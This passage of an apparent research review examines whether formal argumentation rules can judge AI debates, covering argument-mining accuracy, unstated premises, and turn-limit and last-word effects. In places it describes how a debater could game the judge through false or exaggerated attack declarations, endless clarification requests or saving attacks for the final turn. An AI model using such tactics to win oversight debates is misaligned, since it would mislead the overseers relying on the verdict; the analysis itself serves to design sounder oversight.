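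On five of seven test sets, this method was more accurate than a majority vote among three independent runs using a similar prompt. It was equally accurate on one set and slightly less accurate on the other. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.2%. Compared with picking the answer with the highest base score, applying the semantics corrected more wrong answers than it introduced on six of the seven sets. This is better evidence for a semantics than the human debates provide. But the experts chose their own answers and had no reason to defend a false one, whereas AI debate assigns a debater to do so.

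*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a formal method with AI debate, using the same three kinds of claims as Freedman and colleagues. In the formal method, two small open models wrote arguments about a claim, GPT-4o mini scored the arguments and the claim, and DF-QuAD computed the verdict. In the debate, the same two models debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other opposing it, and GPT-4o mini chose the winner.

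With two layers of arguments, the formal method beat every arrangement of the debate on the reasoning and medical claims, but the best debates were slightly ahead on the misconception claims. Debate accuracy also depended heavily on the models' roles, which a developer can't arrange favourably without knowing the right answer. With Llama and Phi as debaters, accuracy on the misconception claims ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%, depending on which model spoke first and which defended the truth.

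Having GPT-4o mini set the claim's starting score, instead of fixing it at 0.5, raised accuracy by 13 points on average. With three models writing the arguments, the best results were 3.5 points above GPT-4o mini's own accuracy on misconceptions and 1 point above it on reasoning, but 2.7 points below it on medicine. The formal method was applied to separately written arguments, not to the debate transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a semantics would have judged those debates better than GPT-4o mini did.

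No published experiment seems to have turned transcripts of AI debates with known answers into argument graphs and checked the computed verdicts against those answers, although suitable debates exist. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models read a text and defend opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the transcript. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses claims about Covid-19 and climate change, and reports that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on the order of the speakers. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the judge marks each debater as correct or incorrect, and can mark both as incorrect. A formal judge could do the same if each debater's answer had its own node in the graph.

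Debates about a text the judge hasn't read would make the best first test, because the judge has less basis for a prior opinion. Researchers could build a graph from each transcript, give both answers a starting score of 0.5, and compare the rule's accuracy with that of a model reading the same transcript. They would need to report deadlocks separately, since a rule that decides only the easy debates could look more accurate than a judge who has to decide them all.

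## Extracting attacks and supports from debate text

Before a rule can judge an AI debate, a person or program has to turn the transcript into a graph of attacks and supports. People can do this by hand for a few dozen debates, as Bricman and colleagues did, but a judge that scores thousands of training debates needs a program. If the program draws the wrong attacks or supports, the rule is applied to a graph that misrepresents the debate.

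### Four steps and three awkward sentences

Alfano and colleagues divide argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations from text, into four tasks. A program cuts the text into units, classifies each unit (as a claim or a premise, for example), decides which pairs of units are related, and labels each related pair. Many systems combine the last two tasks by labeling every pair as attack, support or neither.

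Suppose two debaters take turns to say the following about the bridge:

1. The town should close the bridge, because the inspection found cracks.
2. The inspection was thorough, I grant you, but the cracks are only in the paint.
3. Would the engineers have ordered an ultrasound test for a paint problem?
4. They order that test for every bridge, every year.

Most readers would take each sentence as an attack on the one before it. Nothing attacks sentence 4, so the grounded extension is {2, 4} and the bridge stays open.

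Sentence 2 begins with a concession. A program that relies on the opening words will record it as supporting sentence 1, which then has no attacker, so the bridge closes. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) found about 6,900 errors on sentences with such a contrast, more than for any other pattern they examined. These sentences are also common, so the count alone doesn't prove that they are harder to classify. In one example, a speaker says they support the right to own guns, then calls for steps to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The open model gpt-oss-120b classified this as no argument.

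Sentence 3 is a rhetorical question, so a program that looks for statements may drop it. Dropping it would not change the verdict here, because sentence 4 defeats it, but would have reversed the verdict if the debate had ended with sentence 3. In Pietroń and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b found no argument in a question about why schools should force students to wear uniforms they dislike.

Sentence 4 is an undercut, an attack on an inference. It accepts that the engineers ordered the test but denies that this is evidence about the cracks. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who concludes from a wet lawn that it rained. The reply that the sprinkler ran overnight attacks that inference without disputing that the lawn is wet. A program that compares sentences 3 and 4 may find that they agree, since both say that the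 engineers ordered the test. If it misses the attack, sentence 3 defeats sentence 2 and the bridge closes.

Pirozelli and colleagues' system uses a language model to examine each attack separately and, if the attack is an undercut, draws the arrow to the inference instead of the conclusion. Two annotators rated its undercuts 2.90 out of 3 on average, but only eight of the texts contained undercuts.

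### Accuracy when people have already marked the arguments

Programs are most accurate when every text is known to take a side. Pietroń and colleagues gave ten models arguments from Args.me, a collection drawn from debate websites, and asked whether each was for or against a thesis. GPT-5.2 agreed with the recorded answer 91.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 78.0% on UKP, a collection of sentences about eight controversial topics, where models could also answer "no argument". UKP's human annotators had agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.723. The most common model error was to find an argument in a neutral sentence. This suggests that models are better at telling which side an argument is on than whether there is an argument at all, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

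Asking each question in four wordings and taking the majority answer, with the model's stated confidence as a tiebreaker, raised accuracy on UKP to 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 77.2% to 82.1% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of the remaining errors may be the annotators' own. Pietroń and colleagues had someone re-examine 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2's answer differed from the original annotators'. This person judged the model right on 87 and wrong on the other 355.

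Both collections measure a sentence's stance towards a topic, but building a graph requires relations between pairs of arguments. The test closest to a real debate is in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, by Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026). They collected 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. Two experts labelled each pair as attack, support or neither, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts agreed on 76.6% of pairs, and their kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Cunningham and colleagues take this range as a sign that relations are harder to classify on some topics than on others.

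Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels on 74% of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68%, and Qwen3 30B, an open model, on 64%. None had been trained on these debates. The best model did about as well as could be expected given how often the experts disagreed. This is a problem for a formal judge, because roughly a quarter of the pairs may have no agreed relation for even a better model to identify.

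Attacks seem to be the hardest relation to recognise. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested programs on 2,407 pairs of marked units from 80 student essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.578 overall but scored only 0.412 on attacks. RoBERTa-large, an older model that they trained on similar essays with only 160 attacks, scored 0.522 overall and 0.167 on attacks. These low scores matter because attacks are the only relation in a Dung graph. But the test set had only 42 attacks, and a debate would contain many more.

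Baba and Chudziak also used a small AI debate to label the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash first estimated the probability of each label. If the top label's probability was above 0.7, the program accepted that label. Otherwise, two copies of the model argued for the two likeliest labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided. This method, called confidence gating, raised the overall score to 0.585 and the score on attacks to 0.427.

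The gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is tiny, and Baba and Chudziak chose the threshold on the same pairs they used for the score, which inflates the result. Still, debating only the gated pairs was clearly better than debating all 2,407. The gated debates corrected 84 labels and made 48 wrong, while debating every pair corrected 249 and made 236 wrong. Building graphs this way also reintroduces a holistic model judge, which now decides individual arrows instead of the whole debate.

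Training a large model on one kind of text can produce better scores on that kind. According to *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), a Llama 3 70B model that Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq trained for argument mining reached an F1 score of 0.747 at deciding whether and how two arguments in abstracts of medical trials were related. Stronger models have since appeared, so current scores may be higher, but more capable models can't remove the disagreement among human annotators.

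### Raw text and new material

In all these tests, the program received the units as input. When it has to find them itself, errors in the units carry over into the relations. Pirozelli and colleagues measured this on the medical abstracts and on student essays, using prompted OpenAI models. The table shows F1 scores for finding the units and for finding which units are related, including scores for an older system that Morio and colleagues trained for this purpose in 2022.

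| Texts | System | Units | Relations, from raw text | Relations, with units given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | Prompted (2026) | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Medical abstracts | Trained (2022) | 0.71 | 0.40 | – |
| Student essays | Prompted (2026) | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| Student essays | Trained (2022) | 0.85 | 0.56 | – |

An arrow can be correct only if the units at both ends are correct. If 60% of units are correct, both ends will be correct for roughly 36% of pairs. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.52 gives about 0.19, close to the observed 0.21. The same calculation for the essays gives 0.025, and the observed score was lower.

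The scoring is strict, however, because a unit counts as found only if its boundaries match the annotators' exactly. Including the word "because" can make a unit wrong, along with all its arrows. In a more lenient test on 42 short arguments from a textbook, where small differences in wording didn't count, the system found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 80.6% of the relations right. The 80.6% excludes arguments in which fewer than two units matched. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably when they reran the system on the same text, which is a problem for a judge valued mainly for its consistency.

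Training on one collection often fails to carry over to another. Cunningham and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that other researchers had trained on eight collections of argument pairs. On the European Parliament debates, it chose the right label 21% of the time, less often than random guessing among the three labels would. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, based on how well models find argumentative units in online discussions. Mistral 22B scored 0.270 after training on those discussions and 0.167 after training on 45 other tasks about arguments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 with no special training. The scoring also requires exact unit boundaries.

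AI debates would be new to all of these programs, so the results for untrained models on the parliamentary pairs are probably the best guide. AI debaters may be easier to process than politicians because they often name the point they are answering. But they may also write longer and denser arguments than any in these collections.

### Checking a finished graph

A developer could have another model review the graph to try to catch the errors. In a later study, *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and planted one structural fault at a time, such as a missing field, a reference to a nonexistent argument, or a circle of supports. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each graph three times and detected between 96% and 100% of the faults at least once, depending on the type of fault.

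The model was less reliable on correct graphs. It wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 as faulty, and on 6.2% of them its answer changed between identical requests. It flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained an undercut, compared with 5.6% of those that didn't, and it sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An ordinary program found every planted fault in about a thousandth of a second, with no false positives. Bąba and Chudziak sensibly recommend running such a program first and using the model only for questions that no program can settle.

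The program cannot check whether an arrow matches the text, which is the question that matters most here. A graph in which sentence 2 supports sentence 1 is well formed, so the program would pass it even if the text shows no such support.

Bąba and Chudziak also propose computing the grounded extension and flagging any graph whose main claim is defeated or undecided. This makes sense for an essay, since an author rarely sets out to refute their own thesis. In a debate, however, the main claim may well deserve to lose, and rechecking only the flagged graphs will tend to produce corrections that favour the side defending it.

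### From a wrong arrow to a wrong verdict

If a graph has 20 relations and a program gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole graph is right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Even this may be too hopeful, because the program also has to leave unrelated pairs alone. Twenty arguments form 380 ordered pairs. If 20 of these are real relations and the program wrongly connects 5% of the remaining 360, it adds 18 false arrows, nearly as many as there are real ones. (GRASP's model judges, who scored every pair, found at least slight attacks almost everywhere.)

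A wrong graph can still give the right verdict. In the four-sentence exchange, missing the attack from 3 on 2 doesn't change the verdict, because 2 is accepted either way. Missing the attack from 4 on 3, or the one from 2 on 1, reverses it. Missing both the attack from 4 on 3 and the one from 3 on 2 leaves the verdict correct, because 3 no longer attacks 2. If the program finds each of the three attacks independently with probability 0.9 and invents none, the graph is right 73% of the time and the grounded verdict 82%.

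Some argument graphs tolerate far more extraction errors than others. If a claim faces ten separate, unanswered objections, a program can miss nine of them and the claim is still rejected. In other graphs, a single invented attack that nobody answers is enough to get an argument rejected when it should have been accepted.

Under a gradual semantics, an extraction error changes an argument's strength instead of changing whether it is accepted or rejected. In the three-argument bridge debate, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.375 when every base score is 0.5. If the program misses the attack on the claim, the strength rises to 0.5, an error of 0.125. If it reads the attack as a support, the strength rises to 0.625, which is twice the error.

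Some errors come from the design of the system. Pirozelli and colleagues' program starts from the conclusion and works outwards, and it never records an attack from an argument it has already processed on a later one. If c and d attack each other in the bridge debate, the program records d's attack on c but omits c's attack on d, which turns a stalemate into a win for keeping the bridge open.

Another of its steps, which users can switch off, deletes a direct arrow wherever a longer path connects the same two arguments. Suppose someone objects that the inspector examined the wrong bridge. This attacks the claim that the town should close the bridge, and it also attacks the reply that the cracks are only in the paint. Since that reply attacks the claim too, there is a longer path from the objection to the claim, and the step deletes the direct attack. The objection now attacks only the reply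 about paint, so it defends the claim it was meant to defeat. A formal semantics, which uses only the arrows, would then accept that the town should close the bridge. The deletion is harmless in a diagram for human readers, because they can see what the objection means.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A program that misses rhetorical questions will consistently disadvantage debaters who use them. Models also seem to be biased towards one side on some topics. On the death penalty, 43% of the errors made by Pietroń and colleagues' three best models came from labelling neutral sentences as opposed to it. If this bias carried over to graphs, it would keep adding attacks on the same side, and averaging over many debates wouldn't remove it.

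Cunningham and colleagues designed their main experiment to evaluate summaries, but it also gives some idea of how omissions can affect a proposal's strength. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to build graphs from the transcripts of two debates and from summaries of the same debates, then computed the strength of each proposal with DF-QuAD. One proposal, on continuing a programme for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the transcript graph. Its strength was 0.89 in the graph of a summary that kept only one attack on it, and 0.54 in the graph of another that kept six.

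Depending on the debate and the summary, only 19% to 53% of proposals stayed on the same side of 0.5. Many had started so close to 0.5 that a small change moved them across it. The model also made mistakes in both sets of graphs, such as counting a remark about wasteful state aid as an attack on the proposal about better regulation. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of missing arguments from that of wrong arrows. A direct test would take human-drawn graphs, such as those of Bricman and colleagues' 35 debates, delete or relabel arrows at realistic rates, and count how many verdicts changed.

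### Letting the debaters draw the arrows

A developer could avoid much of this by making the debaters declare the relations between arguments themselves. Each turn would consist of numbered arguments, written as plain statements, each followed by a list of the earlier arguments it attacks or supports. People would find this tedious, but an AI system can learn to follow this format.

Nobody would then have to cut the text into units or search 380 pairs for relations, and most of the awkward sentences would disappear. The second speaker would submit "the cracks are only in the paint" as an attack and leave out the compliment to the inspectors. The next speaker would have to turn the question into a claim, such as that the engineers suspected more than paint damage. The speaker who replies about yearly tests would name the step that the reply attacks. A simple program could check that every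 arrow points to an existing argument.

Declarations remove the errors of reading, but debaters can make false ones. A debater could declare that the bridge's historic value attacks the ultrasound result, when it doesn't. It could also exaggerate a real attack. Suppose the case for cracks in the steel rests on both an ultrasound test and a drilled sample. The objection that the ultrasound device was uncalibrated undermines only the ultrasound evidence, but if the debater declares it as an attack on the whole argument, the evidence from the drilled sample is lost too. Requiring debaters to name the premise or inference they are attacking would make this harder.

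Omissions are harder to prevent. A debater who first says that the cracks are only in the paint, and later that a contractor repaired the cracks in the steel, has no reason to declare that the two claims conflict. A debater who questions the calibration won't declare that the ultrasound result counts against the objection. The opponent has a reason to point out both, so the rules should let either side add arrows between any two arguments and challenge the other side's arrows.

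Someone must then rule on the challenges. Deciding whether one statement attacks another is a much smaller task than judging a whole debate, and a judge can explain the answer in a sentence. But the experts who labelled the parliamentary debates disagreed on almost a quarter of such questions, and the arrows that debaters dispute will probably be harder to judge than average. A single ruling can also decide the outcome, as it does when the dispute is over whether c and d attack each other.

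Argument mining could still check the attacks and supports that debaters declare, with a person reviewing only those where the model's label differs from the debater's. If the model is right 74% of the time, a debate with 20 honestly declared attacks and supports would produce about five false alarms. A person could review that many for a single important decision, but a thousand training debates would produce about 5,000.

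## Unstated premises

Someone who says "The inspection found cracks, so the town should close the bridge" relies on the unstated premise that a cracked bridge is unsafe. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. If a program leaves a gap in the graph because it overlooked a sentence, rereading the text will fill the gap, but rereading won't recover a premise the speaker never stated.

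People often leave out premises that everyone accepts because stating them wastes time, but leaving premises out can also hide doubtful claims. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) cites research on Italian campaign slogans. Voters let contestable claims pass when a slogan only implied them, but objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims openly.

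### Why a formal judge needs the premise

The bridge graph relies on an unstated premise. Argument b, that the cracks are only in the paint, doesn't contradict anything stated in a. The inspection did find cracks, and b includes no claim about closing the bridge. Readers see an attack because they supply the premise that a bridge with cracks is unsafe, which b gives a reason to doubt in this case.

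An attack in ASPIC+ requires a contradiction, so a program that follows ASPIC+ can draw the arrow from b to a only if the graph contains that premise. If the debate ends after b and the graph contains the premise, b attacks a and nothing attacks b, so the grounded extension is {b} and the bridge stays open. If the debate ends there but the premise is missing, b doesn't attack a, so the grounded extension is {a, b} and the bridge closes.

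One could treat the link between cracks and closure as an inference instead of a missing premise. Hitchcock's *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?* doubts that people leave out premises as often as the traditional account implies. If the link is an inference, b becomes an undercut, but the program still has to identify the unstated assumption the inference depends on to recognise b as one.

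### What speaker and hearer share

In full, the argument for closing the bridge might have three premises:

1. The inspection found cracks.
2. A bridge with cracks is unsafe.
3. The town should close an unsafe bridge.

*Real Arguments are Approximate Arguments* (Hunter, 2007) defines a complete argument as a consistent set of premises that entails the claim and contains nothing superfluous. An enthymeme keeps only some of those premises, and the ones it keeps entail neither the claim nor its negation.

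In Hunter's model, the speaker estimates, from 0 to 1, how far each premise is common knowledge between the two parties, and drops every premise above a threshold. If the speaker scores the three premises at 0.2, 0.9 and 1 and the threshold is 0.7, it states only the first. The hearer then tries to recover the others from its own estimate of what they share. The two estimates can differ, so a hearer who scores the second premise at 0.3 may not see how cracks lead to closure, or may fill the gap with a different premise.

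Hunter proves that dropping premises in this way never changes which side wins. The proof assumes that the speaker starts with a graph of complete arguments, shortens each one, and keeps all the arrows. A judge with only a transcript has to work out the arrows from the shortened arguments, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

In *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2008), a hearer who doesn't understand why cracks matter can query the argument, and the speaker then supplies the second premise. Both update their view of what knowledge they share, so the speaker can leave that premise out next time.

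Asking for the missing premise doesn't help when the hearer wrongly believes they have understood. *Enthymemes in Dialogues* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2020) adds moves for this case. Suppose the second debater answers a by saying that the town resealed the road surface in May. The first debater can ask "So?", and the second explains that water can no longer reach the steel. If the first still can't see the relevance, they can ask what the second thought the original argument meant. The second replies that they thought the cracks were dangerous because water gets in through them. The first can confirm this or correct it, perhaps by saying that the cracks show the steel is failing under its load. After this correction, the remark about resealing doesn't count against a, so the graph should have no arrow from it to a.

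In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), Xydis set out to prove that, under some conditions, an enthymeme has the same status in such a dialogue as in the Dung graph built from everything the parties have said. In the 2022 handbook, he reported a system with this kind of guarantee. According to the 2020 paper, such a match could be expected only if the participants play "logically perfectly". A debate with a turn limit could end before the correction about the steel, leaving the graph with an arrow that rests on a misunderstanding.

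### Two readings and opposite verdicts

When nobody asks, whoever builds the graph has to choose the premise. Suppose the whole debate consists of a and one objection:

- a: The town should close the bridge, because the inspection found cracks.
- e: Most bridges have cracks, and nearly all of those bridges are safe.

On a strict reading, argument a has the unstated premise that any bridge with cracks is unsafe. Argument e contradicts this premise, so e attacks a. Nothing attacks e, so the grounded extension is {e} and the bridge stays open.

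On a cautious reading, the unstated premises of a are that cracks are a warning sign and that the town should close a bridge with a warning sign until engineers have checked it. Argument e is compatible with these premises, because it may be wise to check this bridge even if nearly all cracked bridges are safe. Neither argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is {a, e} and the bridge closes.

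Both readings are reasonable. The strict one is the simplest rule that connects the speaker's words, and the cautious one is closer to what an engineer would probably mean. A gradual semantics doesn't avoid the problem. With base scores of 0.5, DF-QuAD sets the strength of argument a at 0.25 on the strict reading and 0.5 on the cautious one, so the verdict also changes under Han and colleagues' rule that a claim is true if its strength is at least 0.5.

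A common response is to charitably choose the reading that makes the argument best. *Enthymemes* (Paglieri and Woods, 2010) describes the most popular version, which picks whatever removes the argument's fault with the least adjustment, and rejects it in principle. In a debate, a charitable judge also helps one side by supplying a cautious premise that the opponent never had a chance to attack. The opponent might have pointed out, for example, that closing every bridge that has a warning sign would cut off half the county.

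An uncharitable judge might read the first debater as assuming that every cracked bridge is unsafe. The debater may then lose for failing to defend a claim it never made. *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016) makes a similar point about formal models, in which badly completing an enthymeme (an argument with unstated parts) can add mistaken attacks to the graph.

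Logic alone isn't enough to choose between the readings. Adding "if the inspection found cracks, the town should close the bridge" makes the argument valid, but a premise like this can make any argument valid. For example, "The mayor dislikes the bridge, so the town should close it" becomes valid with the premise that the town should close any bridge the mayor dislikes. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore use validity only to check that no step is missing. They also require the reconstruction to fit an argumentation scheme, a template for a common pattern of everyday reasoning.

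In one example, a tweet argues that nobody had proven a vaccine would prevent infection, because Birx, an American health official, says so. The argument scheme for relying on a knowledgeable person includes the premise that the person is in a position to know, which the tweet leaves unstated. Schemes narrow the choice of missing premises but may leave more than one candidate. For example, the strict reading of argument a applies a general rule and the cautious reading recommends a precaution, and both are familiar patterns of argument.

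Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators often disagreed even about whether a tweet left anything unstated that needed filling in. At least three trained people checked each of 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration for unstated content that took a side. They agreed moderately on whether a tweet contained such an enthymeme, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Alpha ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches, depending mainly on who was annotating.

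People would presumably agree less on what the missing premise is. In an earlier dataset, people wrote the premise linking two claims, and their wordings overlapped by only 32%. Different words can express the same premise, so this figure probably exaggerates the disagreement.

### How well models recover unstated premises

Early results on identifying unstated premises looked better than they were. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), from 2018, gives a reason, a claim and two candidate premises, and asks which premise connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the reason is that someone looks forward to reading the comments on articles, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. The correct premise is that comments are a welcome distraction from work, and the wrong one is that they always distract the person from work.

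BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% on this test, three points below untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) showed that the score came from cues in the data, such as the word "not" appearing more often in correct answers. When they rebalanced the items so the cues no longer helped, the models they tested did no better than chance.

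In recent experiments, language models write the unstated premises. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, gave DeepSeek v3.2 a reason and a claim and asked for one, two or three steps between them. A program then translated every sentence into logic and checked whether the claim followed. It treated phrases with similar meanings as equivalent, which Hunter (2022) had proposed in *Understanding Enthymemes in Deductive Argumentation Using Semantic Distance Measures* for cases such as "dad" and "father".

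The table shows how often the program found that the claim followed in cases where it should have. ANLI is a collection of short stories in which a missing event explains how one observation led to another. Each figure is based on 250 items.

| Added premises | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The correct one from the dataset | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One step written by the model | 48.0% | 62.4% |
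| Two steps | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three steps | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The premises that the datasets count as correct made almost no difference. They may leave gaps of their own, or their wording may differ too much from the claim's for the program to match them. The model had the end point of each chain, so it could choose wording that led there. The higher scores show that the program could follow the model's chains more easily, but those chains may not be what the arguer had in mind.

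*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) came closer to what a formal judge needs. Its program classified 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts by whether the first statement supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy was 42.6% without added premises, about 51% with one and 55.5% with four. Guessing would give 33.3%.

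Even these scores are too favourable, because the model was given the correct relation when it wrote the premises. A judge who already knew whether one statement attacked another wouldn't need the program. The model also wrote no premises for unrelated pairs. Because the model had the correct relations, many of the remaining errors probably arose when the program translated sentences into logic and compared them.

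Longer chains of premises raised accuracy, but they also commit the speaker to more claims. One text argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. Adding the single premise that odour harms the environment is enough to connect the reason to the conclusion. In the model's longer chain, the smell indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. A speaker who mentioned only the smell would have to defend all of these claims, and the opponent could attack any of them.

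A program must also detect that a premise is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise) and tested it on 149 new tweets. Their best version found 71% of the enthymemes, but 46% of the tweets it flagged didn't contain one. A current large model might do better. Baba and Chudziak cite an experiment in which models that debated each other evaluated implicit premises better than a single model did.

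These experiments compare a model's output with a label, or test whether a claim follows. None involves asking the original authors whether they accept the premise. In an AI debate this would be easy, because the author is a program that can still be queried.

### Letting the debater confirm the premise

The dialogue rules of Xydis and colleagues already include this step. When one party states what it assumed the other meant, the other must reply by confirming or correcting it. A debater therefore can't reject every reading and leave its argument vague. Their paper sets out the rules but doesn't test them on people or models.

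If the judge asks a debater for its unstated premise after the opponent has objected, the debater will choose a reading that escapes the objection. Asked after e, for example, the first debater will say that it meant the cautious premise all along. If the judge asks before the opponent replies and holds the debater to its answer, the opponent can attack the premise that the argument actually uses. The debater can still choose the cautious premise, but it then has to defend the policy of closing bridges with warning signs.

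A judge could also refuse to count an argument until the speaker completes it, as in the holiday example from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues. If the user says only that Dubai has unethical labour practices and gives no source, the remark doesn't yet defeat the case for Dubai. This rule gives speakers a reason to complete their arguments, but it also settles a burden-of-proof question, namely who must supply the missing premise.

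Clarification can take up much of a debate. Xydis and colleagues illustrate their rules with a conversation about whether Alice can afford a restaurant, and seven of its nine moves request or provide clarification. In the fully formal version, nine of the eleven moves do.

In a debate with a turn limit, an honest debater can lose because it has to explain what it meant. In the example with twenty bolts, an honest debater with twenty turns could not finish if it had to use one of them to explain itself. A losing opponent would then have a reason to keep asking for explanations.

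Clarifications could have a separate limit, so that they don't use up turns meant for arguments. Debaters could also attach the linking premises to each argument when they first make it, which takes no extra turns. A program could check that the premises entail the claim, if the debaters write them in a form it can translate reliably. However, the judge and the opponent would have more text to read. With two added premises per argument, a debate of twenty arguments would contain forty more statements, each of which the opponent could attack.

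## Burden of proof and unanswered arguments

An opponent who faces forty extra statements will leave many unanswered, so a formal judge needs a rule for treating the unanswered ones. The grounded rule accepts every argument that nobody attacks, and everything else it accepts depends on those arguments. In the three-argument bridge debate, the claim that the town should close the bridge therefore wins only because the debate ended before anyone replied to the ultrasound result.

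### Why a debater might not answer

The debater who wants to keep the bridge open may have left the ultrasound result unanswered because it agrees that the cracks reach the steel, overlooked the calibration records, or ran out of turns. Or it may think the result is irrelevant because it has a better argument elsewhere.

Prakken (2005) gives an example of the last case in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Instead of defending the newspapers, Olga objects that the car's top speed is very high. If Paul can't answer that, she never needs to return to the airbags.

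Only agreement is a good reason to count an unanswered argument as accepted, but the graph is the same in all four cases, with a node for the ultrasound result and no arrow pointing at it. DF-QuAD is more cautious, since an argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps its base score, but that score is also the same whatever the reason for the silence.

### The last word

Suppose two debaters take turns, each attacking the other's latest argument, and the debate ends after a fixed number of turns. If whoever builds the graph draws each attack in one direction only, the last speaker wins regardless of what either side said. Nothing attacks the last argument, so the grounded rule accepts it, rejects the one before it, accepts the one before that, and so on back to the start. The side that opened therefore wins after five turns, and its opponent wins after six. If the last two arguments attack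 each other, the grounded extension is empty, so neither side wins, but the last speaker has still avoided a defeat.

DF-QuAD reduces the effect. With every base score at 0.5, the strength of the opening claim over six turns is 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.344 and 0.328. Each new argument changes the result half as much as the one before. But the values alternate above and below one third, so a judge with a threshold of one third would still give every debate to the last speaker.

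Having the last word is a sensible test when it means that no available argument can answer it. In the game that Jha and colleagues describe, a line of play ends only when no argument in the graph attacks the last one. With a turn limit, the schedule determines who speaks last. This does no harm if the judge can check the final statement directly, but most debates don't end with such a statement. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate does, because it ends with a single number to test.

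One possible remedy, banning new arguments in the final round, only moves the last speaker's advantage one round earlier. A human judge may find closing summaries useful, but a summary adds no arrows to the argument graph, so it can't change which arguments a semantics accepts. The last speaker in the previous round therefore wins.

Debaters could instead submit each round's arguments simultaneously, so that nobody speaks last, but then both sides' final arguments would go unanswered. Suppose that in the final round one side submits the ultrasound result, in reply to the remark about paint, while the other submits a new objection that closing the bridge would cut off the hospital. The grounded rule accepts both, and the hospital objection defeats the claim. Simultaneous turns therefore favour whoever opposes the claim, because a single unanswered attack is enough to defeat it. If each side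 defends an answer of its own, as Alice and Bob did with Alaska and Bali, each can defeat the other's answer in the final round and neither wins.

A debate could also continue until both sides pass, so that no argument goes unanswered because a debater ran out of turns. But the side that is behind has no reason to pass. Prakken points out that debaters can almost always find another argument by looking things up or asking other people, and that a filibustering debater can challenge the premises of every new argument. He expects many realistic disputes to end because the parties agree to stop or someone else decides they should.

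An unpredictable ending would prevent debaters from saving their best attack for the last turn. But if both could always find another attack, the verdict would be nearly random. With a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each turn, the side that speaks first would win 53% of the time.

### When a question counts as an attack

If a debate ends when someone stops it, the judge needs a rule that determines the winner at any moment. Otherwise a debater can avoid losing by never conceding and waiting for the other side to give up. Prakken's 2005 paper proposes such a rule.

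Every move after the first replies to an earlier move by the other side, and either attacks it or surrenders to it. A debater can attack a claim or premise by asking "Why?", a "Why?" question by giving a reason, and an argument by giving a counterargument. A debater surrenders by conceding or retracting. A move is "in" if every attacking reply to it is "out", or if the other side has surrendered to it. Otherwise it is out. A move with no replies is therefore in. Modgil uses essentially the same rule but calls the moves winning and losing. The side that made the opening claim is ahead if that claim is in.

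Suppose the first debater claims that the town should close the bridge. The claim is in until the second debater asks why, which puts it out. The first answers that the inspection found cracks, so the question is out and the claim is back in. The second says that the cracks are only in the paint, and the claim is out again. The first asks how the second knows that. Nobody has answered this question, so the remark about paint is out, and the argument about cracks and the original claim are both in.

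A bare question counts as an attack because a debater who asserts something is responsible for defending it. In a Dung graph, an unsupported assertion stands until someone finds an argument against it, but under the dialogue rule a one-word question suspends it. This helps a debater who suspects a falsehood but can't yet prove it. The rule also makes the last-word problem worse, because the last speaker may need only a question to suspend an opponent's assertion.

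### The perfect-play theorem

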